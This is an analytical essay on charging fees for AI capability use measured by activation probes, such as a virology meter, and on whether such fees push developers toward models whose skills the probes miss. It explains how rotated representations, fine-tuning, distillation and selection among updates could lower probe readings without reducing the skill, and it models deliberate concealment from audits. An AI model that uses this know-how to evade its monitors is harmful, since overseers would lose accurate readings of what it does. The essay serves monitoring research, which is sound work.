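# Would charging for AI capability use push developers toward models whose skills monitors cannot see?

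## What it would mean to charge for the use of a capability

Suppose a company trains an existing language model further for laboratory work. It agrees to pay the ordinary rate for questions about freezer inventories and an added fee each time a monitor detects the model using advanced virology. While the model produces an answer, the monitor compares the model's internal activity, rather than the wording of the question, with a pattern that the monitor's builders have linked to virology. A monitor whose output sets a charge is a meter. Its reading is the amount of skill use it reports, which may differ from the true use, the amount that actually takes place.

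Such a fee would make a dangerous skill expensive to use casually and leave a record of who used it. The company would pay less if it used less virology, or if it ended up with a model that is just as good at virology but gives a lower reading on the monitor. The likelihood of the second outcome depends at least as much on how neural networks store knowledge as on the size of the fee.

### Activations, probes and further training

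A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through processing steps called layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. A representation is how the model encodes a piece of information or a skill in its activations, usually as a pattern across many of the numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input or output from the model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score. To build one for virology, researchers would run the model on labelled examples, some that need virology and some that do not, and adjust the probe's weights until the scores separate the two groups, leaving the model itself unchanged. Since the model computes its activations anyway, reading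 them takes very little extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation.

To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the property that the monitor flags at that threshold. The AUC (area under the curve) summarizes the probe's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a random example with the property scores above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUC can still miss many of the inputs it is meant to catch. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*,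 tested a probe on 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones and measured an AUC of 0.962. At the stricter of their two thresholds, the probe flagged 2% of the harmless requests and caught 67.6% of the harmful ones. At the looser one, it flagged 5.7% and caught 78.7%. If an operator used that probe to charge for harmful requests, between a fifth and a third of them would go uncharged, depending on the threshold.

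The laboratory company modifies the model before running it. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, which alters its weights (the stored numbers that determine how it computes) and can therefore alter its activations. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular low-cost method, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, a typical add-on consists of two thin tables whose product is added to the original. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the original count, but the add-on acts on every token, so the activations may still change a lot. Distillation goes further and trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model learns to give the old one's answers, but the basic procedure does not require it to use the same activations.

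### Billing by the token and billing by the skill

Most commercial AI pricing is based on quantities unrelated to subject matter. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) sorts the public pricing of 75 AI products and services in mid-September 2026 into seven types. They include prepaid credits, per-seat pricing, metered use and subscriptions with a quota. Subscriptions with a quota covered 16 of the 29 offerings from AI-native companies that published a price. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere charge software developers by the token, and the price on a given model is the same whether the tokens are about virology or part of a wedding speech.

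None of the seven types charges by the skill a model uses or by anything read from its activations. The closest is outcome pricing. The software company Intercom, for example, charges $0.99 for each customer-service query its AI agent resolves. Gupta found outcome pricing almost only in customer service, and he explains that a resolved query is "observable and auditable enough to serve as a contractual billing event". Token counts roughly meet that standard, although a provider can misreport them. A virology reading meets it less easily, because no event in the world corresponds to the model using virology the way a closed support ticket corresponds to a resolved query. To dispute the charge, a customer would need access to the activations and the probe, as well as an independent standard for what counts as virology.

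*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the main government regimes that set computing thresholds for AI, including the EU AI Act, which presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations. All of them regulate according to the computation used to train a model, and none imposes obligations on inference, when the finished model answers requests. Neither this comparison nor Gupta's survey includes a scheme in force that charges by internal representation. Private contracts could still charge this way without outsiders knowing, since 23 of the 52 AI-native offerings in Gupta's survey publish no prices.

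### Proposals for pricing dangerous skills

The proposal closest to a capability meter is called Risk Tokens, and it has two versions. In the simpler one, the company that serves the model runs a classifier over the text of each prompt and answer. A general question about protein folding costs the normal rate, while a question about toxin synthesis, or a series of attempts to get around the model's refusals, costs much more. According to the proposal, a successful jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards) takes 50 to 500 attempts. Those attempts cost a few dollars at ordinary prices, but they could cost hundreds or thousands if the price rose with each one.

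The more ambitious version bases the price on what happens inside the model, using circuit tracing, a technique for following which internal concepts a model activates on its way to an answer. A base rate is multiplied by factors for the risk of the prompt, how far the trace runs through dangerous knowledge, and the predicted harm of the output. With invented factors of 2, 3 and 4, a request with a base cost of one cent would cost 24 cents. Costs compound when a trace touches several dangerous areas, which is meant to catch questions that look harmless one at a time. When the proposal appeared, tracing even a short prompt took a few hours of human effort. A probe takes less work because it looks for one pattern instead of following the model's path to an answer.

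Both versions charge the user, who can reword a prompt but does not train the model. The fee creates an incentive to change the model's representations when whoever pays it also shapes the model, as the laboratory company does. A provider whose customers pay the fee has a similar but weaker incentive, because a model with low readings is cheaper to use than a rival with high ones.

An older proposal uses no internal readings. The developer removes biology data, especially virology and synthetic biology, from its main model's training material and checks that the model is weak in the subject. It then fine-tunes a copy on the missing data and offers that copy through a separate endpoint, open only to approved customers. Customers must prove their identity and pay perhaps five times the usual price, which is meant to discourage unnecessary use and help cover the cost of monitoring. Several automated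 monitors score each exchange, and human experts read the most suspicious ones. Anyone the experts catch seeking a weapon loses access and faces referral to the police.

The arithmetic behind that plan shows that billing for a capability requires much more reliable detection than banning people who misuse it. Suppose the monitors catch each misuse query only 5% of the time, and that a dangerous project needs 100 queries. The chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%, and one is enough for a ban. A billing system with the same detection rate would charge for only about five of the 100 queries. Charging for the endpoint works even with poor monitors, because the price depends on where a request is sent. A model whose activations were harder to monitor would save its customers nothing there, though a developer who let virology leak back into the main model would save them a good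 deal.

Fine-tuning by customers is the plan's acknowledged weak point, because a customer might train in knowledge that the monitoring models lack. The suggested remedy is to reserve fine-tuning for large corporate contracts. The laboratory company would presumably qualify for one, so it could still fine-tune a model.

### Probes already at work

The part of a capability meter that takes the reading already exists. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. Such a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a second language model read the same request, and the two work well together, with the probe settling the clear cases and the larger model handling the doubtful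 ones. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that use a probe first in this way.

In November 2026, Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI reported the probe whose AUC appears above. It has about 350,000 parameters, reads 5,120 numbers per token from one layer of the company's model Beam, and produces a new score at every token. On long working sessions, with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of the harmless sessions used for calibration, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a language model that read the same passages as text caught 72.7%. The team also built the probe into two programs that companies use to serve models. When it ran on its own graphics processor, it slowed output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Computing requirements are therefore a poor reason to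 think that nobody will build a capability meter.

These probes detect misuse and do not set bills. Billing for a skill would require a different measurement, because a misuse probe has to distinguish between purposes. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions that look like attacks in their training data so that the probe would score them low. A defender who studies a break-in and an attacker who plans one may use much the same skill, and a good misuse probe flags only the attacker. A meter for the skill would have to charge both. The same applies to virology, where the ordinary paying customer is a vaccine researcher whom a misuse probe should not flag.

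A meter must also measure how much a capability is used, and a probe can be good at detecting use in a session but poor at locating it. Alfano and colleagues trained matched pairs of probes, one with a label for each passage and the other with a single label for the whole session. Both kinds scored about 0.95 at ranking whole sessions, on a version of the AUC restricted to low false-positive rates. At picking out the harmful requests within sessions, the probes with passage labels scored about 0.90 and those with session labels about 0.64. Charging per use would therefore require passage labels, which are more expensive.

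Charging for use would also turn a monitor's errors into billing errors. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks. Most of a laboratory company's traffic would be harmless requests that resemble the ones being charged for. If a virology meter wrongly flagged 6.7% of those, a company with 900 other biology requests and 100 virology requests would pay for about 60 virology uses that never happened. The company would then have a legitimate reason to want a lower reading, and its complaint could be hard to tell from a dishonest one.

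The simplest probe in the same study erred in the opposite direction. It averages its score over the whole prompt, and it missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% of those in very long ones, where the average diluted the harmful request. Better designs cut the miss rate for long prompts to about 3%. The misses came from a change in the format of the prompts alone, without anyone training the model to escape the probe. The operators had also set the threshold to limit false alarms, giving one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic the same weight as ten points of missed attacks. That is sensible for an alarm that would otherwise interrupt millions of innocent people, but a meter with the same threshold would undercharge from the start.

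Virology would need its own probe. Alfano and colleagues list biological weapons as future work that requires its own training data, policies and tests. Their current probe is also specific to one model, Beam, whose weights were held fixed while the probe was trained. How well a probe works after a customer fine-tunes the underlying model is a separate question, and the laboratory company's bill would depend on the answer.

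### The argument in four premises

The worry that charging for a skill would produce models whose skills the meter cannot detect depends on four linked claims all being true.

1. A lower reading saves the developer money. This is true when the charge follows the reading and the payer has some control over the model. It is false for the separate biology endpoint, where the price is the same whatever the activations look like. The saving must also exceed the cost of obtaining it.

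2. Models exist that have the same skill and give a lower reading. A probe responds to one pattern, and another model might do equally good virology with a different one. "The same skill" has to mean the same performance on virology tasks, including hard ones, since a model that gives a lower reading because it has become worse at virology is no counterexample to the meter. If no model can do advanced virology without producing the pattern, the argument ends here.

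3. Ordinary development would reach such models. They might exist and still be so rare that nobody would come across one without a search. Four routes could lead there. Drift is change in a model's representations caused by further training that does not aim at the monitor. Training pressure arises when a developer puts the monitor's score into the objective that training optimises. Selection is the choice among finished models or designs partly by their readings. The last route is design, in which a developer picks an architecture that happens to place the skill where the meter does not look.

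4. The meter's keeper, whether a provider, an auditor or a public agency, would not correct the error in time. The keeper can refit the probe, which means training it again on the updated model's activations, and can set the model virology problems to see whether the reading responds. Timing matters as much as method here. If the company updates its model every month and the keeper checks once a year, an error can run through eleven bills.

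Ansari's work, which rates twenty ways of governing AI at the inference stage, gives some support to the fourth claim. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but he concludes that this readiness holds only where the company running the model cooperates, and that fine-tuning removes enforcement mechanisms inside the model. These are expert ratings rather than experiments, and a second rater checked seven of the twenty. They also concern enforcement in general, and a probe that the keeper refits after every update is harder to defeat than a safeguard trained into the model once and then left unchanged.

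### Why a bill might fall

Say that in March the laboratory company's model handles 10,000 virology requests and the meter flags 9,000 of them. At ten cents each the fee is $900, and the other 1,000 requests are hidden use, meaning true use that the meter fails to report. In April the company updates its model. The meter now flags 6,000 requests and the fee drops to $600. (False alarms would complicate the sums without changing the point.)

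The company may have sent a third of its virology questions to human specialists. True use is then about 6,670, the meter still records nine in ten uses, and the fall in metered use is a real reduction, which the fee was meant to produce. Or the update, which was meant only to improve laboratory protocols, may have changed how the model encodes virology. In that case, called unintended movement, true use is still 10,000, but hidden use has risen from 1,000 to 4,000 and nobody at the company knows. Under deliberate concealment the quantities are the same, but somebody at the company intended that result.

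All three histories end in a bill for $600. To tell a real reduction from the other two, the keeper needs a measure of true use that does not depend on the meter. Telling concealment from accident requires evidence of what people at the company knew and intended. That distinction affects the remedy, because refitting the probe may be enough to fix an accidental shift, whereas a company bent on concealment can respond to the new probe by shifting the model again.

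Selection fits neither label well. Suppose the company trains five candidate updates, finds that they do equally good laboratory work, and keeps the one that is cheapest to run, including fees. No one has tried to hide anything or asked why that candidate is cheap. It may answer in fewer words, or the meter may miss its virology. In the second case, the fee has favoured hidden use even though everyone acted in good faith.

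## How a monitor reads a skill from a model's internals

The second premise is that a meter can give different readings for two models that do virology equally well. Unless this is true, hidden use cannot explain why one of the laboratory company's five candidate updates has the lowest fee. Whether it is true depends partly on what the meter computes. Most activation monitors use one of a few simple formulas, and each formula leaves out some kinds of change in the model.

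### Four formulas

Here x is the activation a model computes on one request, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers that can be pictured as an arrow in a space with 4,096 dimensions. To find the difference-of-means direction for virology, d, researchers average the activations on requests that need virology, subtract the average on requests that do not, and rescale the result to length one. A linear probe also has a direction, its list of weights w, and a constant b that raises or lowers every score. In the last row of the table, X and Y hold the activations of two models on the same set of inputs, with one row per input and each column's mean subtracted.

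| Measure | Formula | Changes it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Projection on the difference-of-means direction | d · x | Movement of x at right angles to d |
| Cosine similarity | d · x / (‖d‖ ‖x‖) | Lengthening or shortening x |
| Linear probe score | w · x + b | Movement of x at right angles to w |
| Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation or uniform scaling of all of one model's activations |

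The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, and the double bars mean length (for a table of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares). A projection measures how far x extends along d, so if all of a model's activations grew 10% longer, the readings would be 10% higher. Cosine similarity avoids this by measuring only the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

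A linear probe works much like a projection, but its training also accounts for how widely the activations scatter within each group, so w need not point along d. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) notes that such a probe responds only to the component of x along w. Tsatsos also found that cosines can be unreliable because a few very large coordinates dominate a language model's activations. In one model family, the unscaled cosine between the same two models' directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used. Dividing each coordinate by its typical spread before calculating the cosine made the results stable.

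### The same information at a different angle

Suppose a virology request's activation has length 2 and points exactly along d, so its projection onto d is 2.0. If an update rotates every activation by 30 degrees, moving this one away from d, and the keeper doesn't adjust the meter, the same request reads 2 × cos 30°, or 1.73. After a rotation of 60 degrees it reads 1.0, and after 90 degrees it reads zero. The information is still intact, because the activation has the same length and makes the same angle with every other activation in the model. A meter whose direction had rotated with the model would still read 2.0.

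The effect on a bill depends on the threshold. Suppose that virology activations scatter around that point with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, that other requests scatter around zero in the same way, and that the meter charges for anything above 1. Out of 10,000 virology requests, it charges for about 8,410 before the update, 7,680 after a rotation of 30 degrees and 5,000 after a rotation of 60. At ten cents each, ignoring false alarms, the fee falls from $841 to $768 after the smaller rotation and $500 after the larger one. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89 and 0.76 respectively. The smaller rotation therefore cuts the bill by 9%, but someone who watched only the AUC might not worry about a drop of 0.03.

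The rotated model has to give the same answers to count as having the same skill. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out that any invertible linear change to a layer's activations (one that can be undone, such as a rotation or a stretch) leaves a simple network's output unchanged if the next set of weights undergoes the inverse change. A simple network therefore has any number of variants that behave identically but give different readings on a frozen probe.

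Lee and Kondor (2026) proved a converse in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. It applies to a language model's last layer, where the model multiplies its final activation by a table of weights to score each possible next token. If two models give identical scores on every input, their final activations can differ only by an invertible linear change, plus a constant shift if the scoring step allows for one. The theorem assumes both models' final activations have the same number of dimensions and use all of them. An approximate version covers models whose outputs nearly agree.

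The theorem supports the second premise less than it first seems to. Two models can behave identically and still use different coordinates at the last layer, so a probe trained on the first and left unchanged may well misread the second. But the coordinates differ only by a linear change, and adjusting the probe to undo that change gives every input exactly its old score. Some linear probe can therefore still read the skill at the last layer of the second model. Practical probes, however, tend to read an earlier layer, where the theorem does not apply and two models could reach the same answer by different steps.

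A linear probe can also miss information because it only computes a weighted sum of features. Some properties depend on whether two features match, which no weighted sum can express. On a task that required checking agreement between tokens, Lee and Kondor found that probes able to multiply features together scored 17 to 20 points higher in AUC (on a scale of 100) than linear ones.

Exact twins prove that the second premise can hold, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce them. They are also scarcer in real language models than in simple networks. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that the normalisation and attention steps of a transformer, the standard design for language models, rule out many exact rearrangements of the weights. Experiments are needed to measure how differently two actual models encode the same thing.

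### Comparing whole models

CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing neural networks, avoids the problem of coordinates because it never matches one model's activations directly with the other's. Within each model, it measures how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs in a set. It then scores how well the two models' patterns of similarity agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating one model's activations doesn't change these pairwise similarities, so in the worked example the CKA between the old model and the updated one is 1.0 for both the 30-degree and 60-degree rotations, even though the meter's reading fell by half at 60 degrees.

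CKA changes when activations are stretched along one direction. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a measure that ignored every invertible linear change would give the same score for almost any two models once each activation vector had at least as many numbers as there were inputs.

CKA therefore cannot serve as the meter. It describes a set of inputs and is undefined for a single request, because one activation minus its own mean is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. With two requests, it equals 1 for any pair of models whose activations differ between the two. It also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and a specialised skill may account for only a little of that variation. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which removing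 low-variance directions hardly changed CKA but made probes markedly less accurate.

The opposite error also occurs. Davari and colleagues proved that CKA can fall sharply when one group of activations shifts, even though the same linear classifier still works with the same margin for error, and that a single outlier can have a similar effect. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that a meter has stopped working. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) found little research on how similarity between models' representations relates to similarity in their behavior.

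### Recognising a model's descendants

CKA can help, within limits, to establish where a model came from. This is useful to a meter's keeper who calibrated the probe on one model and wants to know whether the company is running a descendant of it or something else. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, through Llama-2-7B and other models. Models derived from Llama-2-7B had an average CKA with it of 0.96, while unrelated models averaged 0.24. Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama-2-7B through nearly 700 billion tokens of further training, still scored 0.9962.

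That last figure shows that a very large amount of training meant to improve a skill barely registered, at least on general-knowledge questions. This is reassuring for tracing a model's ancestry, but it also shows why ancestry is not enough for billing. Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to tell true answers from false ones in Llama-2-7B's activations. These were about 80% accurate on the model's fine-tuned versions and about 50%, or chance, on unrelated models.

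Later work has been less favourable to the method. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, repeated the comparison with seven newer model families and found an average CKA of 0.718 for unrelated pairs and 0.843 for related ones, with overlap between the two groups. Part of the problem is that small samples inflate CKA. With 200 inputs and 8,192 numbers per activation, two sets of random noise had a CKA of 0.976, which fell to 0.001 after a correction for sample size. The correction did not reliably separate related models from unrelated ones. One small Qwen model still had a higher CKA with an unrelated model (0.685) than with its own chat version (0.674).

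Tang and colleagues think the remaining similarity comes from training, since models that learn from similar text may organise it in similar ways. When they tested this by giving the same architectures random weights, the average corrected CKA between unrelated models fell from 0.69 to 0.46. This convergence makes lineage harder to detect, but it may help a meter slightly. If models that learn virology from the same literature tend to organise it similarly, there may be fewer ways for a model to have the skill and still give a low reading.

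*SELF* (2025) reports that REEF produces severe false positives, depending on the choice of test questions. REEF still ranks possible sources fairly well. In a benchmark of 22 cases in *Beyond QA Matching* (2026), it put a model's true source first in 15 and among the top three in 21. The problem seems to be that a fixed cut-off transfers poorly from one set of models to another, and a meter with a fixed threshold has the same weakness.

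Several newer methods use other evidence of descent. Tang and colleagues track how activations change from layer to layer. Zeng and colleagues compare weights using a corrected form of CKA, and made no errors in separating 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated pairs. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which also uses weights, notes that similar representations do not prove that one model inherited its weights from another.

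Weight comparisons do not detect distillation, which can pass on a model's behaviour without any of its weights. *modelDNA* (2026) describes distillation as "invisible to weight forensics by construction". A keeper who relied on weights would find no link between the old model and its distilled successor, and would have no grounds for assuming that the old probe still worked.

### Probes that survive a change of model

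A keeper would like a measure that, like CKA, is unaffected by rotation, but that also gives a reading for each request. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, built probes of roughly this kind. They choose a few hundred reference examples, called anchors, and run them through every model. They then describe each new input by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors, where the angle between activations u and v is arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)). A virology request might lie 20 degrees from an anchor about viral replication and 80 degrees from one about invoices. A rotation turns requests and anchors together without changing these angles, so it would not have changed the bill in the worked example.

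An anchored probe takes the list of angles as its input, so it works on models of any size. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on some models and applied them unchanged to others, using no labelled examples from the new model. They measured how much of the AUC above chance the probes kept. When predicting whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct, probes trained on the model itself had an average AUC of 81.8 (out of 100), and probes transferred from another model averaged 78.0. Chance is 50, so the transferred probes kept 28.0 of the 31.8 points above chance, or 88%. They kept 85% in safety monitoring and between 91% and 99% on trivia.

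Ordinary probes performed at chance when Bakker and Louizos moved them between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and activations of the same length. The anchored probes transferred well between the same two models, so the information was there in a compatible arrangement. This is fairly direct evidence for the second premise as it applies to frozen linear probes and separately trained models, but updating one model is a smaller change than switching to another.

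AUC overstates how well the anchored probes would work as meters, because billing needs a threshold and a low rate of false charges. Bakker and Louizos report larger losses when they allow only 10% of negatives to trigger a flag. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) retested the method on 30 source-and-target pairings of six models. With the threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, the original anchored probes caught 6.2% of unsafe prompts after transfer, and 40.6% when Alpman and Altun used a difference-of-means direction instead.

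Alpman and Altun did better by estimating the rotation. They ran 600 neutral sentences through both models, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the old probe. A difference-of-means probe rotated this way caught 81.1% of the unsafe prompts at the same false-positive rate, close to the 86.0% caught by a probe built on the new model.

More flexible methods of aligning the two models matched the neutral sentences more closely but transferred probes less well. The top quarter of directions held 97.3% of the variation among the neutral sentences, but about 40% of the weight of a probe for mathematics problems lay in the remaining directions. The flexible methods shrank those directions because they mattered little for ordinary prose. A virology meter could become less accurate in the same way if its operator judged an update by how similar the two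 models looked on everyday text.

The angle between two probes is no better as a guide. On the mathematics task, the rotated probe and the new model's own probe had a cosine of about 0.13, or more than 80 degrees apart, yet the rotated probe kept about 95% of the AUC above chance. A rotation that large would have removed most of the separation in the worked example, but the example assumes that activations scatter equally in all directions, and real ones do not. Tsatsos found a smaller effect of the same kind in distilled models, whose probes lost less than the measured rotation implied.

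Alpman and Altun also found that transfer was strongest for properties of the prompt. It was weaker for sycophancy, where the label recorded whether a model changed its answer to agree with the user, and the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.71. Over all the prompts, 69% of the loss came from a mismatch in direction. On a narrower set, which they call "shared counter-bias prompts", 98% of the loss came from the models behaving differently, so the "wrong" readings partly reflected real differences in behavior. Skill use is a property of what the model does, so sycophancy is probably a closer comparison for a virology meter than properties of the prompt are.

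### What else a probe reads

The discussion so far has assumed that the probe's direction represents the skill. But a probe learns whatever separates its labelled examples, and requests that need virology usually contain words such as "capsid" and "titre". A probe trained on them could end up detecting only vocabulary, which a keyword filter could do with less computation.

Tsatsos tested for this by comparing probes with classifiers that had only the text of the prompt. The training data was XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests use the same alarming words as harmful ones, such as "killing" a computer process and killing a person. The best text-only classifier, which counts short runs of characters, reached an AUC of 0.728. Probes on four base models reached 0.878 to 0.931, so on this set they picked up much more than the wording.

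Much of that advantage disappeared on prompts from a different source, OR-Bench, where the text-only classifier scored 0.640 and the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

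Alpman and Altun's results are more favorable to probes on this point. On 100 harmless prompts that contained trigger words for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), two text classifiers raised false alarms on 22% and 43%, and the transferred probe raised none. The prompts were synthetic, and the two researchers had checked them themselves. On long documents with injected instructions, however, a simple word-count classifier outperformed the transferred probes, scoring 0.84 against their 0.72 to 0.76. How much a probe detects beyond the wording evidently depends on the test, so a good result on one set of prompts is weak evidence of how well the probe will do on another.

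A virology meter with this fault would charge a company for asking the model to correct the punctuation in a paper about coronaviruses. It might charge nothing for a hard question about viral replication that referred to the viruses only by the laboratory's sample codes. If staff started using codes, the readings would fall even though the model, its representations and its use of virology had not changed.

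### Encoded differently or never measured

A low reading on a capable model can therefore have two explanations. The model may encode the skill differently from the model used to build the probe. Or the meter may have been faulty from the start, measuring something other than the skill, such as vocabulary, that has since become less common. Only the first explanation supports the claim that models can have a skill that a sound meter does not detect.

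Bakker and Louizos report a case that looks like the first. Their probes for mathematical correctness, trained on other models, scored 52.4 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, hardly better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 78.5, so its activations contained usable information about whether a solution would succeed. Trivia probes transferred well to the same model. Unlike the other models tested, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts. This may have contributed to the math probes' failure, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of other differences in design and training.

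Even in this case, the transferred probes may have relied on something that accompanies correct answers in the older models, such as a confident style of working, and GPT-OSS may not work that way. If so, the old probes never measured mathematical competence, and the new one may have found a different correlate. The new probe shows that something in GPT-OSS's activations predicts the label, but not that both probes detect the same thing.

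The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. If the encoding has changed, refitting the probe works as long as the labelled examples are good. Refitting doesn't help if the meter is measuring vocabulary, because a new probe trained on the old examples would make the same mistake. Fixing that meter requires new examples, including requests that use the language of virology but don't need the skill, and requests that need the skill but are worded in other terms.

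## When lowering the reading pays better than using the skill less

Whoever sets up a capability fee also decides, perhaps unintentionally, who profits from a wrong reading. The laboratory company gains from a low reading if a regulator or an outside supplier charges it for virology, whereas a provider that runs the meter and bills its own customers gains from a high one. A provider that collects the fee and passes it on to the state earns nothing from a high reading, so its incentives are closer to the laboratory company's.

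*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses the same choice for AI taxes in general, which could fall on developers, on the companies that deploy their models or on data centre owners. It also points out that people respond to whatever quantity is taxed. A tax on the electricity a data centre uses encourages it to use less, while a tax on the capacity it reserves encourages steadier demand. A capability fee is based on the reading, so it directly rewards a lower reading.

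### Sellers who gain from a high count

Billing by the token already gives providers a reason to overreport, because customers cannot see how many tokens a model produced. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. If a model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same word. Competition may make this worse. A provider that advertises half its rival's price per token but reports twice as many tokens earns the same per answer, and its lower advertised price attracts the rival's customers.

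If providers had to publish the model's probabilities for each token, customers could reject a token split that the model was very unlikely to produce. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so a dishonest provider has no known efficient way to maximize the overcharge. But in their tests, a simple shortcut still raised the bill for a small Llama model's answers by up to 11.2% under the most permissive of three sampling settings, and by up to 0.28% under the strictest.

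The proposed remedy is to charge by the character. Among schemes that add up a price for each token, only this one removes the provider's incentive to misreport how the model split the text into tokens. If two ways of splitting the same text had different prices, the provider could profit by reporting the more expensive one whenever the model produced the cheaper one, so removing the incentive requires giving both the same price. Single characters are themselves tokens in these vocabularies, so any text can be split character by character, and its price must therefore equal the sum of the prices of its characters. This rules out a flat price per token as long as some tokens are longer than one character. A provider that now charges $10 per million tokens, with an average of four characters per token, could charge $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same overall, although its profit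 would vary more from one answer to the next.

This works because customers can count characters themselves. If a provider billed for virology instead, customers could not check the count, and the provider could raise its income by loosening the meter's threshold so that it flagged more requests. For a customer with 900 harmless biology requests, each extra percentage point of false alarms would add nine charges. But the provider would also lose money on every virology request the meter missed, so it would have good reason to refit the probe after each update. The worry about hidden skills therefore applies mainly where whoever pays the fee also controls the model.

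### The payer's sum

Take a developer that would use a skill u times a year if it were free, and that now pays a price p for each use the meter reports. It can cut a share r of that use for real, by sending questions to specialists or giving up some projects, at a cost of c·r²/2. It can also hide a share g from the meter, at a cost of k·g²/2. Squaring the shares makes the first few per cent cheap and each further per cent more expensive. For simplicity the meter starts out accurate, so the reading is u(1 − r − g). An audit finds hidden use with probability q and leads to a fine of F for each hidden use. The developer's expected cost for the year is

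pu(1 − r − g) + c·r²/2 + k·g²/2 + qFgu

To minimise this, the developer cuts its use until a little more cutting would cost as much as it saved in fees. The extra cost at that point is c·r and the saving is pu, so r = pu/c. Hiding a little more saves the same fees but adds k·g in costs and qFu in expected fines, so g = (p − qF)u/k, or zero when qF is at least p. (The answers hold as long as r and g together come to no more than 1.)

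Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer uses the skill 100 million times a year at one cent each, so that pu is $1 million. Let c be $10 million and k be $4 million, and leave out audits for now. The developer then cuts its use by 10% and hides another 25%. The reading falls by 35%, so anyone who trusted the meter would think the fee had reduced use by three and a half times as much as it did. The developer pays $650,000 in fees, $50,000 for the real cuts and $125,000 for the concealment, or $825,000 in all. If it could not hide any use, the total would be $950,000.

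In this example, 71% of the fall in the reading is false. That share is c/(c + k), which does not depend on the fee. A higher fee increases real reduction and concealment in the same proportion, so a regulator who suspects that most of the improvement is false cannot lower the false share by charging more.

The size of the bill matters once concealment has a fixed cost, such as retraining the model and testing that it is still good at virology. Hiding use saves the developer in the example a net $125,000 a year, so it would not be worthwhile if the fixed cost were higher than that. The laboratory company, with 10,000 virology requests a month at ten cents each, faces a bill of at most $12,000 a year. With the same k, it would save the most by hiding 0.3% of its use, but the net saving would be $18, too little to justify retraining a model.

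Larger users have more reason to lower the reading. The cost of real cuts probably grows with use, because each question sent to a specialist costs about the same, but retraining a model to lower its reading costs much the same however many requests it will handle. If the developer's use doubled, and c doubled with it, the real cut would stay at 10% and the hidden share would rise from 25% to 50%. Companies whose one model serves thousands of customers have the most reason to lower the reading, provided they pay the fee or compete on it.

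The sum also assumes that a developer chooses to hide a skill and pays to do it. But an update may shift the model's representation of virology by accident, at no extra cost, and a developer that picks the cheapest of several candidate updates may pay extra only for training the others. Then k is close to zero, and even the laboratory company's small fee could matter. The fee wouldn't cause the shift, but the company would welcome the lower bill and have little reason to ask why it had dropped.

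### Audits and fines

Suppose now that an audit finds hidden use one time in ten. The table uses the same invented costs, and the fine includes any unpaid fees the auditor recovers.

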